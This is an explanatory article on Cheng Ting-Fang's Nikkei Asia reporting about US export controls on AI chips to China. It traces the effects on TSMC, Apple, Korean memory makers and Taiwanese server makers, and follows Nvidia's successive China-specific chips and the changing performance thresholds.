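# Cheng Ting-Fang's reporting on US export controls on AI chips to China

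## Who is Cheng Ting-Fang, and what do the US chip rules restrict?

Cheng Ting-Fang is the chief tech correspondent of Nikkei Asia, the English-language business publication of the Japanese media group Nikkei. She works in Taipei, near the companies that make most of the world's advanced chips, and much of her reporting since October 2022 concerns US rules on selling such chips to China. The rules mainly restrict AI chips, which are processors, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), built for the parallel arithmetic that AI needs. They also cover the machines that make the chips. Training or running a large AI system takes a great deal of processing power, or compute, and only a few companies can supply the chips for it, so export controls on chips have become one of the main ways one government tries to limit another country's AI. How well the US rules work depends on factories and purchasing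 departments in Asia, where Cheng has her sources.

Her usual co-author is Lauly Li, a Nikkei Asia tech correspondent since March 2018, according to the Hinrich Foundation's *Lauly Li*. Peel's *Nikkei Asia captures international business reporting prize* describes the three articles on disrupted supply chains that won Cheng, Li and their Seoul colleague Kim Jaewon the 2022 Hinrich Foundation Award for Distinguished Reporting on Trade. The Hinrich Foundation's *Cheng Ting-Fang* lists earlier awards from the Society of Publishers in Asia (SOPA) for her work on China's chip ambitions and the US crackdown on the Chinese technology company Huawei. She and Li won SOPA's technology reporting prize in 2025 for a series on how Chinese industry has responded to US restrictions, Nikkei Asia (2025) reported. The Society for Advancing Business Editing and Writing awarded a 2026 prize to a group of articles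 that included theirs on state-backed Chinese laboratories helping blacklisted chip suppliers, according to Nikkei Asia (2026).

### How she reports

Much of what is new in her articles comes from unnamed people who work for suppliers or the suppliers' customers and could lose a job or a contract by talking openly. She and Li combine these sources' accounts with company filings, analysts' estimates and on-the-record interviews. *The resilience myth* (2022), their July feature for Nikkei Asia, for example, draws on interviews conducted over five months with more than two dozen senior executives in the US, the EU, Taiwan and Japan. It opens with an account from unnamed people familiar with the meetings, who said that TSMC, the world's largest foundry (a company that manufactures chips designed by others), sent a team to Japan in mid-June to ask its equipment suppliers why they could not deliver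 on time.

Sources of this kind can establish particular events in the trade, such as a late delivery or a cancelled order, because a chip passes through so many firms that a reporter with contacts at several can check their accounts against each other. They are much less reliable on totals, since a supplier knows its own orders but has to guess at the market's. One executive told Nikkei Asia that boxes were arriving with perhaps ten pieces out of an order of a hundred, but that does not measure any shortage across the market. Suppliers also usually cannot tell what a Chinese buyer will do with a chip, which matters because the stated aim of the rules is to stop military use. A company that is losing Chinese sales may also want Washington to relax the rules, and readers cannot take a source's interests into account without knowing who the source is.

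Sometimes the text shows which details have been confirmed. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto silicon. People familiar with the matter told Cheng and Li that ASML had extended the wait for several models to two years. An ASML spokesperson acknowledged some delays, but the two-year figure comes only from the unnamed sources.

### "The Resilience Myth"

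The article came out ten weeks before the US rules, when governments were promising more than $100 billion to bring chipmaking home. In it, Cheng and Li argued that no country can easily build a whole chip supply chain, a point Cheng returns to repeatedly in her later reporting. They traced small parts upstream and found dependencies that subsidies for chip factories don't address. One Japanese equipment maker was short of valves, tubes and pumps. Those parts need special plastics called fluoropolymers, and only two companies, Chemours of the US and Daikin of Japan, supply one essential variety. Fluoropolymer makers need the mineral fluorspar, and China controls nearly 60 per cent of its production.

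ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines depend on mirrors from the German company Zeiss. Several executives told Nikkei Asia that a replacement partner would need five to ten years of joint development to get initial results. The consultancy BCG counted at least 50 chokepoints in the chip supply chain, which it defined as items where one country or region holds 65 per cent or more of supply. By its count, the US dominates chip design tools and at least 23 types of essential equipment. Japan leads in critical materials and Europe in industrial gases.

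China had been trying to escape this dependence for years. It started a national chip fund of 138.7 billion yuan in 2014 and added 204 billion in 2019, yet local production rose only from 12.7 per cent of the country's chip needs to 16.7 per cent in the decade to 2021. This is good evidence that becoming self-sufficient in all kinds of chips is slow and expensive. It is weaker evidence about AI chips alone, because a determined government could concentrate its money on a narrow range of products and accept high costs. The National Press Foundation, which gives the Hinrich award, was therefore right to include "at least for now" when it summarised the article as finding that the Western and Chinese chip industries are impossible to separate.

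Cheng reports and seldom argues for a policy. Calling resilience a myth is a blunt judgement about what is feasible, but the article neither recommends nor opposes export controls, and it doesn't imply a position on the risks of AI.

### Where US technology enters the supply chain

An AI chip and the system around it take shape in roughly five steps.

1. **Design.** Nvidia and AMD, both American, design leading AI chips and leave the manufacturing to others. Chip designers everywhere rely on electronic design automation software, which turns a circuit of billions of transistors into a blueprint. The three leading suppliers of it have most of their staff in the US, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis by a Washington think tank.
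2. **Tools.** A chip factory, or fab, needs hundreds of machines, materials and chemicals. American firms such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA make many of the machines, while ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron make others.
3. **Manufacture.** A foundry turns the design into silicon. Taiwan made 92 per cent of the most advanced logic chips (those that compute, as opposed to storing data) in the late 2010s, according to *Clash or Consensus*. China's leading foundry, SMIC, is well behind. US technology is present here in the machines, and in the engineers who visit to keep them running.
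4. **Server assembly.** Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, mount the chips on boards and build the boards into servers.
5. **Data centre.** An operator links large numbers of servers and uses them for training, which builds an AI model from data, or for inference, which is running the finished model. Most programmers who do this work with CUDA, Nvidia's software, and that makes it costly to switch to another company's chips. CSIS cites an estimate that Nvidia had 95 per cent of AI chip sales in China in 2022.

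The US makes few of the physical goods in this chain, but it supplies products at the first two steps that nobody could replace quickly, and every later step depends on those two. The October 2022 rules make use of that dependence.

### The October 2022 rules

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls within the US Commerce Department, released the rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule describes its purpose as military. It says China uses advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military decisions, run autonomous weapons systems and do the calculations behind nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also cites surveillance of Chinese citizens, and all the dangers it names come from what the Chinese state might do with AI.

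The US restricts chip sales to the whole of China because of what both governments call military-civil fusion, China's policy of making commercial technology available to its armed forces. The US had tried a narrower restriction in 2015, when it stopped Intel from selling high-end processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres. But according to CSIS, the National University of Defense Technology obtained the banned chips through shell companies and kept building leading machines with them. By 2022 the Biden administration had given up trying to separate civilian buyers from military ones.

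Officials also spoke of a broader aim. Three weeks before the rule, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in a speech that the US had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as semiconductors, according to a history of the controls in The Wire China, a news magazine. Judging whether a rule meets each aim takes different evidence, because it could slow Chinese AI companies considerably and still leave China's army with all the chips it wants. An army's needs may be small compared with those of a commercial data centre.

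The simplest rules are those on chips. Anyone sending China a chip that exceeds set limits on computing speed and on data exchange with other chips, or a computer containing one, needs an export licence, which is government permission to ship a controlled item to a given buyer or country. BIS reviews most applications with a presumption of denial, so the licence requirement is in practice a ban. The requirement applies even to an American company that wants the chips for its own data centre in China. Nvidia soon designed products for China that fell just under the limits.

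On chipmaking tools the rule works in two ways. It puts certain advanced machines on the control list, so that they need a licence for any destination in China. It also requires a licence for any item under US export rules, however ordinary, if the exporter knows it will go towards making advanced chips at a Chinese fab. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) sets out what counts as advanced:

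- logic chips with non-planar transistors (ones that rise above the silicon surface) at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, where a smaller number means a more advanced process;
- DRAM, or short-term memory, at a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less;
- NAND flash, or long-term memory, with 128 layers or more.

BIS applies a presumption of denial to license applications for Chinese-owned fabs, but decides case by case for fabs in China owned by multinationals. The difference matters to TSMC, which has a plant in Nanjing.

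These thresholds are at or below what Chinese companies could already do. SMIC had reached mass production at 14 nanometres that same year, eight years after Intel. Earlier US policy had tried to keep American industry about two generations ahead, and CSIS concluded that the new policy aimed to push Chinese chipmaking back from its existing level. The rule also restricts components that a Chinese company might use to build its own chipmaking machines, which blocks the most obvious workaround.

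The restriction on people took effect on 12 October, between those on tools (7 October) and chips (21 October). "US persons", a legal term that covers American citizens, permanent residents and companies, now need a licence to support the development or production of advanced chips in China. Support includes shipping or servicing equipment that is not itself under US export rules. Older law mostly restricted such help only when the person knew that it contributed to a weapons programme, and BIS argued that military-civil fusion had made this too hard to know. The provision has force because advanced machines need constant attention from their makers' engineers, so a fab that owns its equipment can still be in trouble if nobody comes to repair it.

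### The foreign direct product rule and the Entity List

A law that covered only goods leaving US ports would not restrict an Nvidia chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a customer in China, because the chip may never enter the US. The US government had already met this problem with Huawei. In 2019, the first Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign organisations that may receive controlled US items only under licence. Suppliers responded that their goods were not US exports because they did not leave from US shores. In 2020, the administration turned to the foreign direct product rule, which The Wire China calls an obscure provision. The rule applies US controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment, and it allowed the Commerce Department to stop TSMC from selling to Huawei.

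The October 2022 rule extended the method from one company to a class of chips. Suppose a Chinese firm designs a powerful AI chip and sends the design to TSMC. TSMC needs a US licence to deliver the finished chip from Taiwan to that firm if two conditions are met. First, the chip must exceed the rule's performance levels and either be the "direct product" of specified US technology or software, or come from a plant in which a major component is such a direct product. Every advanced fab uses American machines, so the chip meets this condition. Second, there must be "knowledge" that the chip is going to China, or into a computer that is going there. A foundry that ignored the requirement would risk losing access to American machines, which CSIS considers irreplaceable for now.

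The "knowledge" standard is a weak point because a foundry sees a design and a customer's name, and the customer may be a front. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes that this standard limits companies' liability for the end use of their exports, though BIS requires them to look into warning signs.

A stricter version of the foreign direct product rule applies to 28 Chinese organisations that were already on the Entity List. Seven are national supercomputing centres, and others include the chip designer Phytium and the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii. CSIS interprets the rule as barring them from having any type of chip made abroad. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury adds organisations to the list by majority vote and can remove them only by unanimous vote. One drawback of listing organisations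 by name is that names change. In November 2020 Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium, and the Congressional Research Service reports that BIS never listed Honor, which went back to working with American suppliers.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised its chip limits to cover the products Nvidia had designed to fit under the old ones, and extended the licence requirements beyond China to Macau and 21 other countries under US arms embargoes (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, 2023). It also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China or any of these other places, so that Chinese firms could no longer buy the chips freely through foreign subsidiaries.

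## How did the rules affect Taiwanese suppliers?

The October 2022 rules alarmed investors in Taiwan's chip industry far more than they reduced its sales. Nikkei Asia covered the rules almost daily for the first ten days. On 8 October, the day after they came out, it described them as the strictest curbs ever on exports of advanced tools and AI chips. On 10 October it reported that shares in Chinese equipment makers and AI chip developers had fallen sharply, and on 11 October it reported that the restriction on US persons had stranded Chinese-American executives at China's top chipmakers.

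TSMC's shares fell 8.3 per cent that day. Taipei Times (2022) reported that the fall was a record and that chip stocks worldwide lost more than $240 billion. The rules were probably not the only cause, because demand for chips was already weak. Samsung had forecast a 31.7 per cent drop in quarterly profit on the day the rules came out, and the Taiwanese memory maker Nanya called the market "unexpectedly terrible".

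On 12 October Nikkei Asia quoted a Taiwanese executive who warned of "casualties" in the technology industry. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift*, a commentary from later that year, describes the speaker as the head of a leading Taiwanese supplier to Apple and says he likened the US measures to earthquakes. He is probably T.H. Tung, chairman of Pegatron, a contract manufacturer that assembles iPhones. This is an inference from Liu and Strom's *No end to US-China trade disputes, says Pegatron chairman*, which describes Tung discussing the new bans at an industry event at about that time but doesn't quote the "casualties" remark. Tung expected Washington to keep adding restrictions. He saw no common response among Taiwanese companies, since they have different customers and sources of technology, and said Pegatron was quickly expanding production in several countries.

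The next two stories covered TSMC's licence to keep equipping its Chinese plant (13 October) and Apple's decision to freeze a plan to buy Chinese memory chips (17 October). MacDailyNews' *Apple freezes plan to use China's YMTC chips amid mounting political pressure* (2022) credits the Apple story to Cheng, Lauly Li and their colleague Yifan Yu. The Apple story is the only one of these stories confirmed to carry Cheng's byline. Free Malaysia Today's *TSMC gets 1-year US license for China chip expansion*, a reprint of the licence story, names no reporter.

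### The Nanjing licence

People briefed on the matter told Nikkei Asia that the US had given TSMC a one-year licence to keep ordering American equipment for its plant in Nanjing. TSMC declined to comment, but later that day its finance chief, Wendell Huang, confirmed the licence on an earnings call and said it covered both 28- and 16-nanometre production, according to Communications Today's *TSMC gets one-year equipment waiver for mainland China chip plant*.

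TSMC was mainly expanding 22- and 28-nanometre production at Nanjing, an older process that the rules do not restrict. But the plant, which opened in 2018, also makes 16-nanometre chips, which are advanced enough to fall under the rules. In its annual report for 2022, TSMC describes the licence requirement as covering items destined for any Chinese plant that makes advanced chips. On that reading, a single 16-nanometre line could mean that supplies to the whole plant need a licence, including those for the older lines that TSMC wanted to expand.

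The licence covered goods going into TSMC's Nanjing plant, but the limits on finished chips still applied, even to those made in Taiwan. TSMC could therefore install American machines in Nanjing but still could not make advanced AI processors for Chinese designers at any of its plants. Nanjing could not have made leading AI chips anyway, since those need processes much more advanced than 16 nanometres. TSMC also stood to lose some orders from Nvidia and AMD, which could no longer ship their high-end graphics processors to China.

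### Who bore the cost

Mark Li, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, estimated that the rules would affect less than 0.5 per cent of TSMC's 2023 revenue. If Washington widened them to cover the processors in ordinary data centres, Bernstein estimated that they would affect 5 per cent in the worst case. Based on TSMC's revenue of $19.29 billion in the third quarter of 2022, those shares of a year's revenue would be about $390 million and $3.9 billion.

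By this estimate the direct cost to TSMC was very small, partly because the US had already cut off its biggest Chinese customer, Huawei's chip design company HiSilicon. China's share of TSMC's revenue fell from 17 per cent in 2020 to 10 per cent in 2021. Other companies had more to lose in 2022. Nikkei Asia reported on 20 October that the American toolmaker Lam Research expected to lose $2.5 billion in revenue, more than six times the upper end of Bernstein's main estimate for TSMC. Chinese designers of advanced AI chips lost access to the world's best foundry, and a percentage of revenue doesn't fully measure that damage.

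TSMC's later results are consistent with Bernstein's estimate but can't confirm it, because an effect of half a per cent is too small to separate from the other changes in its business. Inquirer's *Taiwan-China, U.S.-China tensions 'serious' challenge for chip industry, TSMC says* reported that TSMC's quarterly revenue had just grown by 47.8 per cent in a year, and that the company cut its 2022 investment budget by at least a tenth in the same month. TSMC's full-year revenue fell by about 4.5 per cent in New Taiwan dollars in 2023, but demand for chips had been weakening since before the rules, so the fall is poor evidence of their effect. Strong growth resumed in 2024, although Washington had brought more of Nvidia's chips under the limits in 2023. In November 2024, according to TVBS News' *Pegatron chair warns of rising U.S.-China tensions* (2024), Tung said that the Commerce Department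 had ordered TSMC to stop supplying AI chips to China. Yet demand from buyers elsewhere more than made up for the lost Chinese demand. In the autumn of 2025 TSMC reported quarterly revenue up by more than 30 per cent on the year before and profit up by almost 40 per cent, according to OPB's *As political winds shift, top chipmaker TSMC looks beyond Taiwan* (2025).

TSMC's management had concerns beyond revenue. Wu (2022), in *TSMC CEO warns of weakening trust among countries*, reported that chief executive C.C. Wei had spoken that December about the dangers of excessive export controls. Wei had a commercial interest in saying so, but TSMC does depend on governments letting it manufacture for chip designers around the world.

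### Apple and YMTC

In the Apple story, the Chinese supplier Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) lost a large customer although no rule forbade the sale. Cheng, Li and Yu reported that Apple had spent months certifying YMTC's 128-layer NAND flash memory for iPhones and had finished by the time the US announced its restrictions. The chips were one or two generations behind those of Samsung and Micron, but supply chain executives said they were at least 20 per cent cheaper. Apple planned to use them first in iPhones sold in China, possibly before the end of 2022. It was considering buying up to 40 per cent of the memory for all iPhones from YMTC, according to MacRumors' *Apple Freezes Plan to Buy Memory Chips From China's YMTC* (2022). MacDailyNews doubted this and maintained that Apple was not considering the chips for phones sold outside China.

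The export controls made YMTC a risky supplier for Apple, even though they restrict what companies send to China and Apple wanted to buy from it. BIS had put YMTC on its Unverified List, and US firms need a licence to share designs or specifications with anyone on that list, which makes it hard to develop a component together. MacRumors explained that YMTC also had 60 days to give US officials the information they wanted or risk a full blacklisting. The new rules restrict equipment for Chinese memory plants starting at 128 layers, so Apple also had reason to ask whether YMTC could keep its machines running.

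The export rules were not the only cause, though. Republican lawmakers had warned Apple in September, before the rules existed, that buying from YMTC would bring intense scrutiny from Congress, and Cheng's sources attributed the freeze to political pressure. In 2026, however, the Office of Senator Schumer's *Letter to Apple CEO Tim Cook re PRC memory producers* cited press reports from July that Apple had begun testing memory from another Chinese maker, CXMT, for devices sold in China. By then there was a global shortage of memory chips.

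### Permission a year at a time

TSMC's first licence ran out in October 2023, and the US extended it that month. Taiwan's economics minister announced the extension without saying how long it would last. Fortune (2023) reported that Samsung and SK Hynix, the South Korean memory makers, had received indefinite waivers a few days earlier. TSMC said it expected permanent permission soon, but it was still waiting the following spring. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, cited a local report that without a new permit, TSMC would have to apply case by case for certain American items for its Nanjing plant from 1 June 2024.

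In 2024 the plant received permanent permission in the form of "validated end user" status, which let suppliers ship controlled goods to Nanjing without separate licences as long as TSMC met security conditions and disclosed certain information to the US government. The status lasted until 31 December 2025. *U.S. pulls TSMC's waiver for China shipments of chip supplies* (Hawkins and Lee, 2025) reported that Washington had revoked it for TSMC and the two Korean companies. In the Korean case, BIS said it was closing "loopholes" that put American companies at a disadvantage. According to TrendForce, a White House official gave Reuters a different reason, which was that the US wanted to be prepared in case its trade truce with China collapsed.

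TSMC's shares slipped by at most 1.3 per cent on the news. Nanjing accounts for about 3 per cent of the company's capacity, and the plant's most advanced process has been on the market for more than a decade. Jin and Lee (2025) reported in *US grants annual approval to TSMC for chipmaking tool exports to China* that the Commerce Department issued an annual licence just before the old status expired, again sparing suppliers from applying one by one. After three years, TSMC again had to seek permission every year, although its earlier permission was supposed to be permanent.

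A one-year licence is awkward for a chip plant because much of its planning and purchasing takes longer than a year. Cheng and Li had reported in July 2022 that ASML's customers faced waits of up to two years for some machines, so a licence valid when a company ordered a tool could lapse before delivery. Machines already in place need a steady supply of spare parts and chemicals. If each shipment needed its own licence, approval could take three to six months, according to a Taiwanese press report that TrendForce cited. The US government estimated that ending the Korean waivers would mean 1,000 more licences a year. Washington has always renewed in time so far, but a manager deciding whether to put a new line in Nanjing has to allow for the possibility that it won't, and that risk discourages investment.

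The Korean companies had far more at stake. SK Hynix got its first exemption only hours before a new restriction took effect, according to The Jakarta Post's *US scrambles to prevent export curbs on China chips from disrupting supply* (2022). This suggests that officials had not worked out in advance how the rules would affect allies' factories. CSIS reported that the companies with one-year licences saw them as a "warning" rather than an "olive branch". SK Hynix's marketing chief told analysts that in an extreme case the company might sell its plant in Wuxi. That plant made half of SK Hynix's DRAM and 15 per cent of the world's, according to Pan, in *SK Hynix executive says Korean chip maker may sell China fab*.

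SK Hynix did not leave China, because memory plants cost too much to abandon over a warning. TrendForce estimated that China would still account for 35 to 40 per cent of SK Hynix's DRAM and 40 to 45 per cent of its NAND in 2025, according to All About Industries' *Samsung, SK Hynix, and TSMC Adjust Chip Manufacturing Strategies*. The DRAM share is lower than in 2022, which would fit a gradual shift of production to other countries, although the two figures may not measure the same thing.

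### Server makers

TSMC can sell its capacity to someone else when a Chinese order disappears, but Taiwanese companies that build servers for Chinese internet firms may find that harder. When the US began to require a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, Taipei Times cited local news reports that named Inventec and Mitac as the Taiwanese companies most likely to suffer, because they supply Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. An unnamed industry expert called the requirement "ridiculous" because Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with the earlier rules. The expert thought that Chinese buyers' large stocks of chips would protect them for a while. Those buyers may still order servers while they use up their stocks, so the effect on the assemblers could also have been delayed.

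The immediate loss from unsold chips fell on the chip designers. Nvidia expected a charge of about $5.5 billion and AMD one of about $800 million. In TaiwanPlus' *Pegatron Head*, Tung says Taiwanese manufacturers won't pay a later 25 per cent US fee on sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, because the client bears such costs in contract manufacturing. Clients do bear fees and losses on unsold stock, but that doesn't help a manufacturer whose client cancels an order.

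### Taiwan's own enforcement

Taiwan also has its own export controls on Huawei and SMIC. In *Taiwan's Export Controls on Huawei and SMIC*, TechInsights expects that these could severely limit Huawei's access to Taiwanese advanced packaging. These techniques join several chips into one unit and are very important for AI processors.

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people with illegally exporting AI servers to mainland China, according to PBS NewsHour's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) puts the number at eight. One of the nine worked for Nvidia and two for the American server company Super Micro. The prosecutors allege that 74 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, which the US bars from sale to China, reached the mainland: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and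 eight through Japan and then Hong Kong. Another 56 never left Taiwan. Some defendants allegedly set up fake websites and falsified information to evade the controls.

A court has yet to test these charges, but if they are accurate, the controls failed at the point of sale. According to the prosecutors' document, any sale of high-end AI servers requires a strict review, and purchases of more than eight also require a visit to the customer's site. Some of the defendants had set up a company in Japan to handle the eight servers sent through that country, the most that could be bought without a visit. The prosecutors call an Nvidia manager, whom they identify only as Chang, the "key figure" who authorised the release of the chips, and they want the maximum sentence of five years for him and three others. Nvidia said it would work with the Taiwanese authorities to resolve the allegations. Super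 Micro said its cooperation had led to the arrest of the two people, whom it described as former employees.

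## How did Nvidia and its Chinese customers adapt to the limits?

For the first few years of the controls, Chinese internet companies could buy powerful AI chips legally because Nvidia twice redesigned its products to fit the rules. Each time, it reduced the kind of performance that the current rule limited and kept most of the rest. Its customers learned to order early when they expected a new restriction.

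### The A800 and H800

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it reached both a computing threshold and a threshold for communication with other chips. The computing score is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation, and the threshold is 4,800. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of a chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. The communication threshold is a total transfer rate of 600 gigabytes a second to and from other chips, not counting working memory. Transfer speed matters most in training, where many chips work on one model and constantly exchange results, so they sit idle longer if the links are slow.

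Nvidia's A100 barely reached both thresholds. Its transfer rate is exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Its score is 4,992, according to *All In*, Goujon and Kleinhans's (2023) analysis for the research firm Rhodium Group. In November 2022 Reuters noticed that Chinese server makers were advertising a substitute called the A800. Lee (2022), in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*, reported that its transfer rate was 400 gigabytes a second. The score was still 4,992, but a chip needed a licence only if it reached both thresholds, so the A800 could be exported without one.

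Nvidia told Reuters that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit. The rule also covers chips that are "programmable to have" the higher rate, so a software cap that buyers could remove would not have been enough. Nvidia had disclosed the restriction on the A100 in late August, and it said that production of the A800 began in the third quarter. Its fiscal third quarter ended in October, so it needed about two months at most. That is too fast for a new chip design, and an analyst who saw the specifications called the A800 a repackaged A100.

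The H800 exposed a bigger flaw in the test. It is a version of the H100, which scores 15,832, more than three times the threshold. Since the rule set no ceiling on computing power for a chip with slow links, Nvidia could sell China a chip with nearly all of the H100's power. Nellis and Lee reported on the H800 in Reuters' *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800* in March 2023, and a Chinese industry source told them that its transfer rate was about half the H100's. By then the cloud divisions of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using it. They also reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Chinese start-ups building language models could look forward to excellent cloud services from all three companies.

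*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, puts the H800's main links at 400 gigabytes a second, against 900 for the H100. The rule counts all of a chip's connections, and Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists another 128 gigabytes a second to the rest of the server. If the H800 kept that connection, its total was 528, still below the limit of 600. The paper also mentions a cut in the H800's 64-bit arithmetic. Scientific simulation and many of the weapons calculations that worried Washington need 64-bit arithmetic, but AI training hardly uses it.

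Analysts disagree about how much the slower links hurt performance. The analyst quoted by Reuters saw a clear downgrade for data centres that use thousands of chips together. Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Wafer Wars*, written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, considered the A800 and H800 nearly identical to the originals in real AI performance, and said Nvidia had shipped hundreds of thousands of the modified chips to China.

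According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, in servers of eight. Its engineers avoided tensor parallelism during training, because it splits individual calculations across chips and needs very fast links. They relied more on pipeline parallelism, in which each group of chips handles some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next group, and they scheduled the work so that chips kept computing while data was in transit. Each server also had eight fast network cards to make up for some of the lost speed. A skilled team could therefore work around the limit, but it took a lot of engineering. Without the same training run on H100s, there is no way to tell how much the H800's slower links delayed training.

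### What changed in October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that chips below the 2022 limits could offer "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. It dropped the transfer threshold and required a licence for chips scoring 4,800 or more on the remaining measure, now called total processing performance. Both the A800 and the H800 exceed that score.

Buyers can get around a limit on the score alone by using a larger number of weaker chips to get the same computing power. If Nvidia cut the A100's design in half, each half would score 2,496, well under 4,800, and two would do roughly the work of one A100. BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The A100 measures 826 square millimetres and has a density of 6.04. Halving the chip halves both its score and its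 area, so the density stays the same. Under the 2023 rule, a data centre chip needs a licence if it scores at least 4,800, or if it scores at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. The half-size A100 would need a licence under the second test.

BIS also used density, a rough measure of how modern a chip is. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that lowering the score threshold to 1,600 without considering density would have caught discontinued data centre chips and consumer gaming chips, which the government did not want to control. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, scores 2,000 but has a density of only 2.45, so it is not controlled.

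Below the licence tier there is a notification tier, where the exporter has to tell BIS 25 days before shipping to China and the government can object. For data centre chips that fall short of the licence tests, it covers:

- scores from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6;
- scores of 1,600 or more with a density of at least 3.2.

Goujon and Kleinhans took the new rule as a signal to chip designers that they should not bother making high-performance products for China, because regulators would eventually restrict those too. Patel and colleagues concluded that Nvidia could not design another China chip, and expected that any legal product would have to return to roughly the level of the V100.

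### The H20

In November 2023, a sales manager at a Beijing distributor described three new Nvidia products for China, including the H20, according to *Nvidia to tailor another set of chips for China clients*. The Chinese outlet CLS.cn reported the story first and said that all three were modified from the H100. SemiAnalysis published the specifications the same month and admitted its surprise in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*.

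The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second or 148 trillion 16-bit ones, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024*. Either figure gives a score of 2,368, below the 2,400 at which the notification tier's first band starts. The chip also needs a density below 3.2 to avoid the second band. Goujon and Kleinhans's figures for the H100 imply an area of about 814 square millimetres, and if the H20 is the same size, its density is about 2.9. On these numbers, Nvidia did not need a licence or have to notify BIS.

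| Chip | Score | Density | Main links, GB/s | Under the 2022 rule | Under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.04 | 600 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.04 | 400 | Free | Licence |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.45 | 900 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | about the same as H100 | about the same as H100 | 400 | Free | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | about 2.9 | 900 | Free | Free until April 2025 |

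Patel and colleagues were nearly right about computing power, since the H20 scores only 18 per cent higher than the V100. But the rule no longer limited the speed of links between chips, and it had never limited memory. Nvidia gave the H20 the H100's full link speed, more than twice the H800's. The H20 also has 96 gigabytes of memory, which it can read at 4 terabytes a second, compared with the H100's 80 gigabytes at 3.35 terabytes a second.

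Fast memory is especially useful for inference. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. When serving one user, the H20 can read the whole model about 57 times a second and the H100 about 48 times, which limits them to that many tokens per second. Serving one user takes so little arithmetic per byte that the H100's extra computing power sits idle. SemiAnalysis put the H20's advantage in language model inference at more than 20 per cent, close to the 19 per cent difference in memory speed.

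These figures are hard to reconcile with Nikkei Asia's 2025 story on H20 stockpiling, which put the chip at about a tenth of the H100's computing power for training and "only 20%" of its inference capability, without naming a source for either number. The training figure is a little low. Nvidia's data sheet lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the H100, but that assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. The export rules exclude sparsity, which halves the figure to 1,979. The H20 has 15 per cent of that, or about a seventh. It has 7 per cent of the data sheet figure, so a tenth may be a rounded compromise between the two methods.

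The H20's output in inference can fall to a fifth of the H100's, but only under heavy load. A chip serving many users at once can read the parameters once for all of them, so arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. At about two operations per parameter for each token, the H20 would reach its computing limit at around 37 simultaneous requests and the H100 at nearly 300. At a little over 200 requests, the H20 would produce about a fifth as much as the H100. This calculation ignores the memory that each conversation takes up, and the H20 has more memory to spare. The H20 is also much slower at reading long prompts, which depends mainly on computing power. Still, "only 20%" is misleading as a general claim about inference. The same article quotes Eugene Lee, an AI engineer in Hong Kong, who said that the H20's configuration is optimised for inference.

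### The rush to buy H20s

After the US imposed a licence requirement on exports of Nvidia's H20 chips to China in April 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had started preparing for such a restriction the year before and had stockpiled billions of dollars' worth of the chips. The copy republished by the technology site KrASIA names no reporter, so it is unconfirmed whether Cheng worked on the story.

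One person briefed on the matter said the three companies had asked Nvidia for a total of around one million H20s, roughly a year's supply, as soon as possible and ideally by the end of May, but that deliveries fell short because of the new licence requirement. A second source valued the rush orders at more than $12 billion and said several billion dollars' worth had shipped before the restriction. Two sources said ByteDance was among the most aggressive buyers. Nvidia declined to comment, and the three customers did not respond.

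The two main figures are reasonably consistent. They imply a price of at least $12,000 a chip, and Lim (2025) reports in *Nvidia takes a $5.5 billion hit from a new Trump ban* that analysts had estimated Nvidia's 2024 H20 shipments to China at $12 billion. That supports the description of a million chips as a year's supply. It doesn't confirm that the orders existed, and the story relies on one source for each figure.

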